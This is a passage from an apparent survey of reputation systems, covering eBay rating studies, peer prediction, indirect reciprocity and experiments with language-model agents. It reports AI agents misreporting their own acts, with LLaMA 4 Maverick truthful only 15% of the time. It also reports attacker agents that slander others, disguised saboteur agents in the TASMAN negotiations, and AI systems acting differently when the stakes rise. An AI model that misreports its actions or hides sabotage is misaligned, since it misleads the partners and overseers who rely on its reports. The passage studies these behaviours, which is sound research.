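Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting ratings by transaction value, but the choice of unit matters. For example, a seller might have made 20 honest sales of $50 each.

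| How the buyer counts the 20 sales | Weight of the record | Estimate for the painting |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per sale | 20 | 0.95 |
| One unit per dollar | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| As a fraction of the painting's price | 0.007 | 0.502 |

Counting dollars makes the seller look even safer. Only the last method works, because it compares past sales with the current one. Under that method, a clean record must have a weight above 2 to lift the estimate above 0.75. This means the seller would need honest sales worth more than twice the price of the painting, or 5,433 sales of $50.

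Whether this prevents the fraud depends on what the seller would lose. Suppose it earns $5 on each $50 sale and its δ is 0.99, so its future profits are worth $495. A fraud pays if it brings in more than that. Buyers who follow the rule will trust the seller with up to $25n after n honest sales, so fraud becomes worthwhile after 20 sales, when the limit reaches $500. Value weighting alone therefore only delays the fraud. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 as well, the record never counts for more than 10 sales, so the limit never exceeds $250 and this seller always does better by staying honest.

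A seller that is about to leave has no future profits to lose, so the rule can only limit the damage. Cheats can also get around it by recording expensive sales to one another, though they have to pay the marketplace's fees. AI systems pose a similar problem, since one that has been reliable on small tasks may act differently when the stakes rise.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

Reputation can keep sellers honest only if buyers reward it. Many studies had compared the prices that eBay sellers with different ratings received, but sellers with better ratings may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment with an established postcard dealer, who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. The dealer made up 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. In each pair, he sold one lot, chosen at random, under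 his usual name and the other under one of seven new names.

In the 198 pairs that Resnick and colleagues analysed, the seller sold 63% of the lots listed under his usual name and 56% of those listed under new names. They estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of the premium is uncertain. Some of the premium may come from direct evidence rather than public reputation, since past customers who had left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under the old name, compared with 11% under the new ones.

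A second experiment with 35 pairs compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings. The ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score on the auction page, where one complaint hardly showed. The sample was small, though, and the researchers had planted the complaints using accounts with no history. In Cabral and Hortacsu's data, by contrast, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7% after the first negative rating. Their study followed sellers over time without assigning ratings at random, so worse service could have caused both the rating and the fall in sales.

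At the median price of $14.99, the premium was worth about $1.23 a sale. A seller who took the money and sent nothing would gain as much as the premium on 12 sales. The premium can deter this only if one fraud costs the seller at least that much in lost business, and a single complaint among 2,000 good ratings might not. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the premium is large enough.

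### Fear of retaliation

Ratings deter cheating only if dissatisfied buyers give bad ones. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other openly, so a seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left negative, neutral or later withdrawn ratings, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Retaliation was rare, but the threat of it can keep many buyers from complaining. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, while in an earlier count, only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative.

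Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies with 192 students in their laboratory market. One kept both ratings hidden until each side had rated or passed up the chance. The other kept the open ratings and let buyers add a detailed rating of the seller, which the seller could not answer. The detailed ratings raised the market's efficiency, the share of possible gains that traders realised, by 27% over the old system. The hidden ratings raised it by 16%, which was not statistically significant. Scores became more informative under both. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of providing high quality under the old system and 80% under either remedy.

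eBay introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007. Buyers used them to say what they would not say openly: about 15% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating still left a positive open one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave a negative rating openly.

In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that overall quality improved as a result. Better information could have driven bad sellers out, or a stronger incentive could have made the remaining sellers try harder. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that less biased ratings made buyers more satisfied but did not make more sellers leave. This suggests that the incentive mattered, although bad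 sellers might also have stayed and sold less.

### Rising scores

Removing the threat of retaliation doesn't make raters candid. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own. The average rating that employers gave workers still rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

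Ratings could have risen because the work improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with two other measures of satisfaction. The first was a private rating, which the platform requested from employers for ten months and promised not to share with workers or other employers. Private ratings fell over that period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars in public. The second measure was the text of the reviews. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from text, and used it to estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the rise over six years, with the rest presumably due to better work.

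They attribute the inflation to the harm a bad rating does. When most workers have five stars, four stars can make a worker lose jobs, so employers become reluctant to give four. This pushes the average up and makes four stars more harmful still. Private ratings started to rise as soon as the platform began publishing their averages, even though workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. Reluctance to harm the worker explains this rise more easily than fear of retaliation does. The consequences that give workers a reason to do well therefore also make the ratings less informative.

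Inflated ratings can still be useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates from a model of eBay that buyers can identify a seller's type with over 95% accuracy after 25 transactions, despite the bias. If everyone knows that four stars is bad, buyers can allow for the inflation. But they can't use ratings to tell good work from excellent work when both get five stars.

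### Paying for honest ratings

Giving an honest rating takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the rater. A marketplace could pay for ratings, but it can't check them directly, because only the buyer knows how the order went. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the marketplace pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report on the same supplier.

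Suppose half of all suppliers are good and deliver 90% of orders, and the rest are bad and deliver 30%. A buyer whose order arrives should expect another buyer to have been satisfied with probability 0.75. A buyer whose order fails should put this at 0.375. The marketplace knows these figures and turns each report into a forecast f, which is 0.75 for "good" and 0.375 for "bad". It then pays

1 − (x − f)²,

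where x is 1 if the other rater reports "good" and 0 if it reports "bad". This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a rater expects the most when the forecast matches its real belief. If the other rater is honest, the expected payments are:

| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Order arrived** | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| **Order failed** | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In both cases, a rater earns about 0.14 more by being honest. The marketplace can multiply all payments to cover the effort of rating or to outweigh a small bribe. But it must know the raters' beliefs well enough to set the forecasts, and Bolton and colleagues point out that the original proposal did not deal with retaliation.

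A deeper weakness of the scheme is that honesty is only one of its equilibria. If all other raters always report "good", a rater earns 0.94 by doing the same and 0.61 by reporting "bad", whatever happened to its order. Always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, in which each rater earns 0.86. Raters earn more in either case than when everyone is honest, which earns them 0.79 on average. Raters who collude, or who get used to giving five stars, can therefore earn more than they would if all were honest, even though their ratings contain no information.

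One remedy is to reward two raters based on how often they agree about the same supplier, minus how often they agree about different suppliers. In the example, honest raters agree 70% of the time about the same supplier and 52% about different ones, a difference of 18 points. Raters who always report "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. The marketplace could also make some test purchases, as Consumer Reports did for its online ratings of merchants, and pay raters for matching the results. Raters could not profit from agreeing on uninformative reports about the suppliers it tested, but the marketplace would have to pay for the orders.

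## Judging agents by how they treat others

In a market, suppliers build records and buyers act on them. Agents that take turns helping one another do both, so an agent that refuses to help a partner because of the partner's record adds a refusal to its own record. Cooperation based on such records is called indirect reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped someone else. Helping you because you helped me is called direct reciprocity.

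Researchers usually use the donation game to study how agents judge one another by their treatment of third parties. In each meeting, one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the recipient probably can't return the favour. Suppose the purchasing agents of many companies can check datasets for one another. An agent loses 1 when it does a check and gains 5 when it receives one. If everyone helps, an agent gains 4 overall from doing one check and receiving another, but it could save 1 by refusing to do its check.

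### Image scoring

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, a rule under which helping raises an agent's score and refusing to help lowers it. Donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. Nowak and Sigmund showed that this kind of cooperation can evolve only if the probability q of knowing a recipient's score is greater than c/b, where c is what the donor loses by helping and b is what the recipient gains.

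A simplified argument explains the ratio. Suppose donors help everyone except agents they know to be refusers. An agent that always refuses saves c each time it is the donor. When it is the recipient, it loses b if the donor knows its record, which happens with probability q. An agent therefore does better by helping if qb > c, or q > c/b. For the purchasing agents, donors need to know more than one record in five. If they knew only one in ten, a refuser would save 1 and lose an average of 0.5.

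### The cost of refusing a cheat

This argument assumes that donors will turn away agents that have refused to help others, but image scoring gives donors a reason not to. Suppose there are three purchasing agents, A, B and C, whose scores are good or bad depending only on their last act. C has just refused to help B, so C's score is bad. C now asks A for a check, and afterwards A will need one from B.

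If A refuses to help C, it avoids losing 1, but its own score turns bad, so B refuses to help A and A ends up with 0. If A helps C, it loses 1 but keeps its good score and receives 5 from B, for a total of 4. A therefore does better by helping a known cheat. If everyone reasons this way, C gets all the help it wants and has no reason to change.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews theoretical work which found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Suppose everyone follows the rule, but technical faults make 1% of intended checks fail. Each failure gives an innocent agent a bad score. The next donor refuses that agent and gets a bad score too. If each agent is a donor once a round, the share with good scores shrinks by 1% every round, reaching 37% after 100 rounds.

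### Rules that consider the recipient

The obvious remedy is to excuse an agent for refusing to help a recipient in bad standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, known as the leading eight. Under all of them, an agent gets a good standing for helping a recipient in good standing and a bad standing for refusing to. An agent in good standing also keeps it after refusing to help a recipient in bad standing. The rules differ in the three remaining cases, all of which involve recipients in bad standing.

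*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. The table compares a donor's standing under each with its score under image scoring.

| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
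| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Both rules reverse A's incentives:

| A's total payoff | Refuses C | Helps C |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 4 |
| Simple Standing | 5 | 4 |
| Stern Judging | 5 | −1 |

Both rules also keep mistakes from spreading. With the same 1% of failed checks, about 99% of agents stay in good standing, because a donor that refuses an unlucky agent doesn't lose its own good standing. The unlucky agent can recover by helping another agent in good standing.

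These results hold when all information is public. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) describes populations that follow the leading eight under that condition as fully cooperative and stable against invasion, meaning that agents with a different rule can't do better and spread. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out the complete set of stable rules for public information, including cases with several kinds of error, and again arrives at the leading eight.

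The purchasing agent can use the same idea when it reads a supplier's record. The supplier with seven successful deliveries and two failures had an estimate of 0.727, just too low for the agent to hire it. If one "failure" was a refusal to serve a buyer that never paid its bills, it is weak evidence of how the supplier treats honest customers. Leaving it out brings the estimate back to 0.80, so the agent hires the supplier.

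### When observers disagree

To judge A's refusal, an observer has to know C's standing. Observers who form their own opinions may disagree about C, and therefore about A. Suppose B mistakenly believes that C is good. When A refuses C, B concludes that A has turned away a good agent, and refuses A in turn. Everyone who saw A's refusal as justified now thinks worse of B, so one misperception has damaged the standing of both A and B, even though both followed the rule.

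In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when agents can misperceive what others do. Even when one of the rules evolves, cooperation may drop considerably if errors are common. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains this in the same way as the example, with an initial disagreement about one agent affecting that agent's later interactions and so producing more disagreements.

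The table of rules shows why Stern Judging is especially fragile. Under this rule, two observers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor whether it helps or refuses. Under Simple Standing, they disagree only if it refuses. Suppose that each agent is a donor once a round, every observer sees every act, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Under Stern Judging, two observers who agreed about everyone at the start will disagree about 28% of agents after 20 rounds and 43% after 50. The figure approaches 50%, the rate expected if both judged at random with even odds.

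Missing information can do similar harm. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) studies observers who see only some of what donors do. An observer who missed C's refusal will judge A by an outdated opinion of C.

Scoring agents on a scale, instead of rating them only good or bad, may reduce the effect of misperceived acts. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) use such a scale in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. One misperceived act then moves an agent's score by a step, whereas under a two-valued rule it would turn a good agent bad.

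### How gossip restores agreement

Observers can also tell each other what they think of an agent. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) mentions early numerical evidence from Hilbe's team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a result that no cooperative rule is stable if observers' opinions are statistically independent. It also cites Kawakatsu and colleagues, who calculated how much gossip a population needs to agree well enough for cooperation to last.

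Gossip corrects an error if the gossipers have independent evidence. If ten observers watched C and one misread what happened, the other nine can correct it. But if only one observer watched and misread what happened, and the other nine repeat its story, all ten will agree on a false account. As with hearsay about suppliers, giving the witnesses' reports less weight doesn't prevent this.

Even so, a shared error can do less harm to the group than a private one. If everyone wrongly believes that A is bad, A loses the help it needed. But because everyone agrees, nobody loses standing for refusing to help A, which stops the chain of retaliation. A can recover its own standing by helping a good agent.

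Experiments with people give some support for judging agents by how they treat others. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had participants play four rounds of a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by holding back. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. This option raised cooperation and earnings. An option to pay to reduce others' earnings had no overall effect on cooperation and lowered earnings. Part of the benefit of gossip may come from being watched, though. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which much of the effect of a gossiping observer came from the observer's mere presence.

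*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can sustain cooperation only if it contains real information. Gossipers may have motives other than informing people, and another study, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, states its main finding in its title.

### RepuNet

Several research groups have tried these ideas on AI agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from reports that groups of language-model agents overuse shared resources or retaliate forever after one betrayal. In its system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short description of every partner it meets and gives that partner a score from −1 to 1. Agents can gossip, which changes the listener's opinion of the agent being discussed, and can cut ties with partners they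 no longer want.

The RepuNet experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to care about the group and others about themselves. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could repay or keep. The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
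|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added only two to four points, about as much as the reported margins of error. These agents could rely on direct evidence and drop partners that had treated them badly, so the experiment is weak evidence for indirect reciprocity. Gossip was also a poor source of warnings, since about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving scenario.

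### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ruled out direct reciprocity by never pairing the same two agents twice. Nine agents played the donation game for 36 rounds, with the same cost of 1 and benefit of 5 as in the purchasing agents' example. The researchers prompted every agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

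In theory, cooperation is possible here if the weight δ that agents give to the next round is at least c/b. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so a donor gives up 1 now to keep a good reputation worth 5 in the next round, and helping is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1. Zhu and colleagues set δ at 0.99 and told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely. They tested eight models, each in its own population. The table shows how often donors helped. In the third column, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning. In the fourth, donors could also describe their own acts, truthfully or not.

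| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Only 0 or 1 | Gossip and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 71% |

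Gossip helped every model, although some results varied widely across the five runs. The strongest reasoning models also responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When Zhu and colleagues lowered δ to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. When they told the agents that the game would end after 36 rounds, no reasoning model helped more than 2% of the time. GPT-4o mini still helped 96% of the time, even though it gained nothing by helping in the last round.

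The drop in the third column suggests that part of the effect comes from what models learned about praise and blame in training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When they told agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, o4-mini returned to 99%, but Qwen3-235B reached only 36%.

They also simulated a market with six sellers, six buyers and public reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, reviews made almost no difference because its sellers already chose high quality 82% of the time.

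The strategy in their proof that gossip can sustain cooperation has the same weakness as image scoring. Donors refuse anyone reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal, so a donor that turns away a known cheat gets a bad report itself and would do better to help. The proof does not consider this case. A rule based on standing would excuse the donor, and messages in plain language could explain why it refused. But in this game the recipient writes the message, so the donor would have to rely on the cheat to report that the refusal was justified.

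### Learning to cooperate from payoffs

Language models start with human ideas about reputation. Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to manage its reputation without that knowledge. This is difficult because the reward for helping arrives indirectly. A donor's act affects what the recipient says, which affects the donor's reputation and therefore how a third agent later treats the donor. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to the rewards that follow, has trouble linking each reward to the act that earned it.

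In their method, the learner builds a model of each partner by observing it. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reward through the partners' reactions. In the main test, one learner faced two partners with fixed rules, one that never helped and one that helped more when its own reputation and the learner's were higher. The learner earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have brought, while the standard methods in the comparison settled on giving almost nothing to anyone.

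When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once in each role, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still used reputation to decide whom to help, but it came to send the same messages about others whatever they did. Indirect reciprocity alone therefore gave it a reason to act well, but too little reason to learn informative gossip. In a prisoner's dilemma against two partners that followed Stern Judging, the learner also found ways to exploit partners in good standing.

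It is easier for one agent to learn among fixed partners than for a whole society to learn from scratch. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which cooperation did not emerge among learning agents until the researchers added either an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies.

Wu and Silva trained whole populations, but they rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation. In their prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents regrouped at random into tables of five each round. They formed opinions of their tablemates and averaged them with those of agents within a set distance. Each agent's reward was its payoff plus its reputation, a number between −1 and 1. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds whatever the distance, and consistently defected when they had no reputations.

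The extra reward could explain most of this result. Defecting raised an agent's payoff by exactly 1 a round, whatever the others did, but the extra reward was 2 higher for the best reputation than for the worst. An agent could learn to cooperate to improve its reputation even if no other agent ever acted on that reputation.

The reach of gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if the agents pick an area bare. Agents can also temporarily remove one another with a beam. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 for agents without them. The apples lasted longer when opinions spread more widely, but they were divided less equally when every agent shared opinions with every other agent. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population and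 had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefits without this added inequality.

### Liars, mixed populations and real stakes

Wu and Silva assume that all gossip is truthful. Zhu and colleagues tested false gossip by adding two attackers that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience. But these attackers were easy to catch, since they refused to help every time they were the donor. The experiments did not include a subtler liar that helps everyone and slanders only its competitors, like the spies that defeated EigenTrust by serving good files.

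The donation game also gives agents little reason to lie about others. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, a recipient's message doesn't affect the recipient's own future payoff, so the recipient loses nothing by telling the truth. A supplier reporting on a rival, however, would gain by lying. Lying was more common when agents could report on themselves. LLaMA 4 Maverick described its own acts truthfully only 15% of the time.

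Another gap is that Zhu and colleagues' agents only played against copies of the same model. A real market would mix different models, and the results suggest that some would exploit others. For example, when the end of the game is known, o4-mini would probably accept GPT-4o mini's help and give almost none back. Different models might also interpret the same criticism differently.

No agent in these studies could lose real money, and the temptations were small. When δ was 0.99, an agent in Zhu and colleagues' game could save 1 by refusing to help, but could expect a net future gain of about 198 by helping. Some models still cooperated when δ was 0.5 and that net gain was only 2. But the gain from refusing was the same in every round, so agents could not build a good reputation through small favours and then exploit it when they had much more to gain.

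## How language-model agents act on trust

A purchasing agent that runs on a language model can misjudge a supplier, or it can judge the supplier correctly and then ignore that judgment. If it correctly puts p at 0.6, too low to justify an order, and places the order anyway, more evidence won't help, because the mistake isn't in the estimate. Experiments therefore need to test separately whether models form accurate estimates of one another and whether they act on those estimates.

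### A saboteur in the negotiations

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, from October 2026, tests both in a negotiation game called TASMAN. Five parties discuss a project, such as permits for freight depots on city streets. They must settle five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a private threshold below which it prefers no deal. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it.

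Four of the five parties honestly want a deal, although one or two of them hold out for more than their threshold. The fifth is a saboteur that wants the talks to fail and hides this behind a plausible role, such as a safety regulator with strict demands. Every game has 7 to 10 deals that all four honest parties could accept, and they can pass any of these without the saboteur.

The same parties play 20 games in a row. After each game, the agents read the public transcript and update a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. The scores start at 0.5 and are all that an agent carries from one game to the next. The researchers compared three ways of computing them:

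- Beta model: the language model counts good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and the beta formula does the rest.
- Rubric: the model works out five measures from the transcript, including how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal.
- Free judgment: the model chooses its own criteria.

Under the rubric and free judgment, the new score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the verdict on the latest game.

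The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, two lightweight models that newer ones now outperform. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in about 95% of games without any trust scores, so the scores could raise that rate only slightly.

### Finding the saboteur

An agent that guessed would rank the saboteur lowest of its four counterparts a quarter of the time. In the games with two hard bargainers, agents did so in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. Over all 20 games, the best method depended on the model:

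| Saboteur ranked lowest | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free judgment | 98% | 75–89% |

The rubric kept scores close together. Gemini's average score for honest parties was only 0.15 above its score for the saboteur, so small misreadings could place the saboteur above an honest party. Most of the parties it wrongly distrusted were honest hard bargainers, which, like the saboteur, reject many offers.

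When free to use its own judgment, Grok had difficulty because it put about half the weight in its stated criteria on consistency, compared with about 40% for Gemini. This favored a saboteur that objected to everything, which is a very consistent way to behave. Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31.

The two models also faced different saboteurs, because all five parties normally ran on the same model. When Grok's agents used free judgment, they ranked a saboteur running on Grok lowest 89% of the time and one running on Gemini lowest about 99% of the time. Part of the apparent difference in judgment therefore comes from how well each model hides sabotage.

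The beta model was never the best method, but it worked well with both language models, which makes it the safest choice for a language model that hasn't been tested. It separated the parties mostly by raising the scores of honest ones to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a stranger starts, because agents reported little negative evidence. This gap is enough to identify the worst of four partners. But TASMAN tests only how partners are ranked, and the purchasing agent needs an accurate score because it compares the score with a threshold.

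### The trust–agreement gap

The researchers gave some agents only their scores and an explanation of what the scores meant. Others also received advice on using the scores, such as to count the votes they could realistically win and to stop trying to persuade a party that would never agree. The table shows how often the games ended in a deal.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
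|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta, scores only | 53.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| Beta, with advice | 50.5% | 50.5% | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 37.0% |
| Rubric, with advice | 45.0% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 58.0% |
| Free judgment, scores only | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Free judgment, with advice | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
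| All scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Scores without advice never raised the agreement rate by a statistically significant amount. Scores with advice raised Grok's rate by 9 to 23 points compared with no scores. Gemini's rate rose by at most 16 points, with no significant gain in the games with two hard bargainers, even though Gemini was excellent at spotting the saboteur.

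The last two rows are controls. Scores fixed at 0.5 test whether the advice works by itself, simply by making agents readier to settle. With these scores, agreement fell below the level without scores in three of the four columns. Random scores test whether agents merely need some difference between partners to act on, and they produced no significant change. Real scores did better than fixed ones in all twelve comparisons and better than random ones in eleven, though many of the differences were small. The advice therefore works only with informative scores, and the scores helped Grok only when it also had the advice.

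The researchers call the unused value of the scores the trust–agreement gap:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with its scores − rate it actually reaches.

The highest rate is the best agreement rate that any wording of the advice could achieve with the same model and scores. Nobody can try every wording, but trying one gives a lower bound on that rate. The researchers recorded the scores that Grok had formed without advice and replayed them to agents that did receive it. With one hard bargainer and the beta model, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap between the rate without advice and the highest rate was at least 30.5 points. Letting agents form new scores under the advice added only 2.5 points, so Grok's main problem was how it used its estimates.

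The scores themselves may have caused some of that gap. Grok reached fewer deals with unexplained beta scores than with no scores, so about 10 of the 30.5 points only return it to where it was without them. With two hard bargainers, the gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemini showed no gap with this advice, but it might have with different wording.

In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with scores and two hard bargainers, at least one proposal that every honest party could have accepted failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. That bargainer usually ranked the saboteur lowest, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise in its private notes that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Grok's agents responded to the advice by accepting more offers from parties they trusted, while Gemini's mostly did not act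 on their trust and kept holding out.

The advice fits this game closely because it covers what to do about a party that keeps blocking deals. Agents would need different advice in a market with several cheats, or with a cheat that adapts. A designer could also make the decision in code instead of leaving it to the model. The purchasing agent's rule, to hire only above 0.75, takes one line, but a negotiation has no rule that simple.

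### Records of teammates

In many systems, several models answer a question and a central model chooses among their answers. Models can learn which peers to trust from a record of their past answers. In tests described in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions, and the strongest models did so more than 85% of the time on harder science questions.

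*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) keeps the record outside the model and makes it depend on the task. The system turns each question into a list of numbers so that it can measure how similar two questions are. When a new question arrives, each of a peer's past answers raises that peer's score if it was right and lowers it if it was wrong. The size of the change is the square of the similarity between the old and new questions, reduced as the past answer gets older.

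This is one way to handle the earlier problem of a supplier with 18 successes in 20 weather orders and one in two medical orders. If the similarity between the two kinds of order is 0.5, each weather order counts for a quarter of a medical one. Ignoring the fading, the supplier's score for the next medical order is (1 − 1) + 0.25 × (18 − 2) = 4. However, a rival with three perfect medical orders and nothing else would score only 3, because the score is a total and so favours long records. This did no harm in the experiments, where every peer answered every question, but it would do harm in a market.

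Feng and colleagues tested the memory with three peers on six sets of questions unlike those used in training. Choosing the peer with the highest score, without looking at its answer, was right 60.7% of the time. Majority voting was right 59.1% of the time, and central models that judged the answers without a memory were right between 56% and 60% of the time. Always using the best peer for each set would have given 60.8%, so the memory did almost as well as this kind of record could. The best combination of memory and central model reached 61.3%.

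The memory helped more when the researchers changed which peer was reliable. Their smallest central model kept choosing the same peer about two-thirds of the time without the memory, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%. Adding the memory raised it to 71%. But when half the history favoured one peer and half another, the memory made the four larger models 2 to 4 points less accurate. Feng and colleagues fairly point out that the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history, but an agent with such a record should rely more on the current answers, and the system had no way to detect when to do so.

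The system also has to learn afterwards which answers were right. A purchasing agent usually finds out whether its data arrived, but a forecasting team may wait years to learn whether its forecasts were right.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for judging each message as it arrives. The method checks for six faults: false facts, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and bad writing. It uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input. In a collection of over 20,000 messages, most with exactly one fault, faulty messages tended to attract more attention, in patterns that depended on the fault. A simple classifier for each fault was trained on these patterns, so a system can block suspect messages and record how often each agent sends them.

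The classifiers separated faulty from sound messages better than GPT-4o's ratings did. He et al. read this as a mismatch between a model's internal signals and its stated judgments. Their comparison can't establish that, because GPT-4o's attention weights are not public and the patterns came from other models. Unlike GPT-4o, the classifiers had also been trained on messages like those in the test. A careful liar writes clearly and stays on topic, so the saboteur in TASMAN would pass most of the six checks.

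### Giving way to the group

An agent may have no record of its peers and see only that they disagree with it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 models answer questions alone, then again after being told what other models had answered. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one.

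| What the peers said | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 23% | 55% | 71% |
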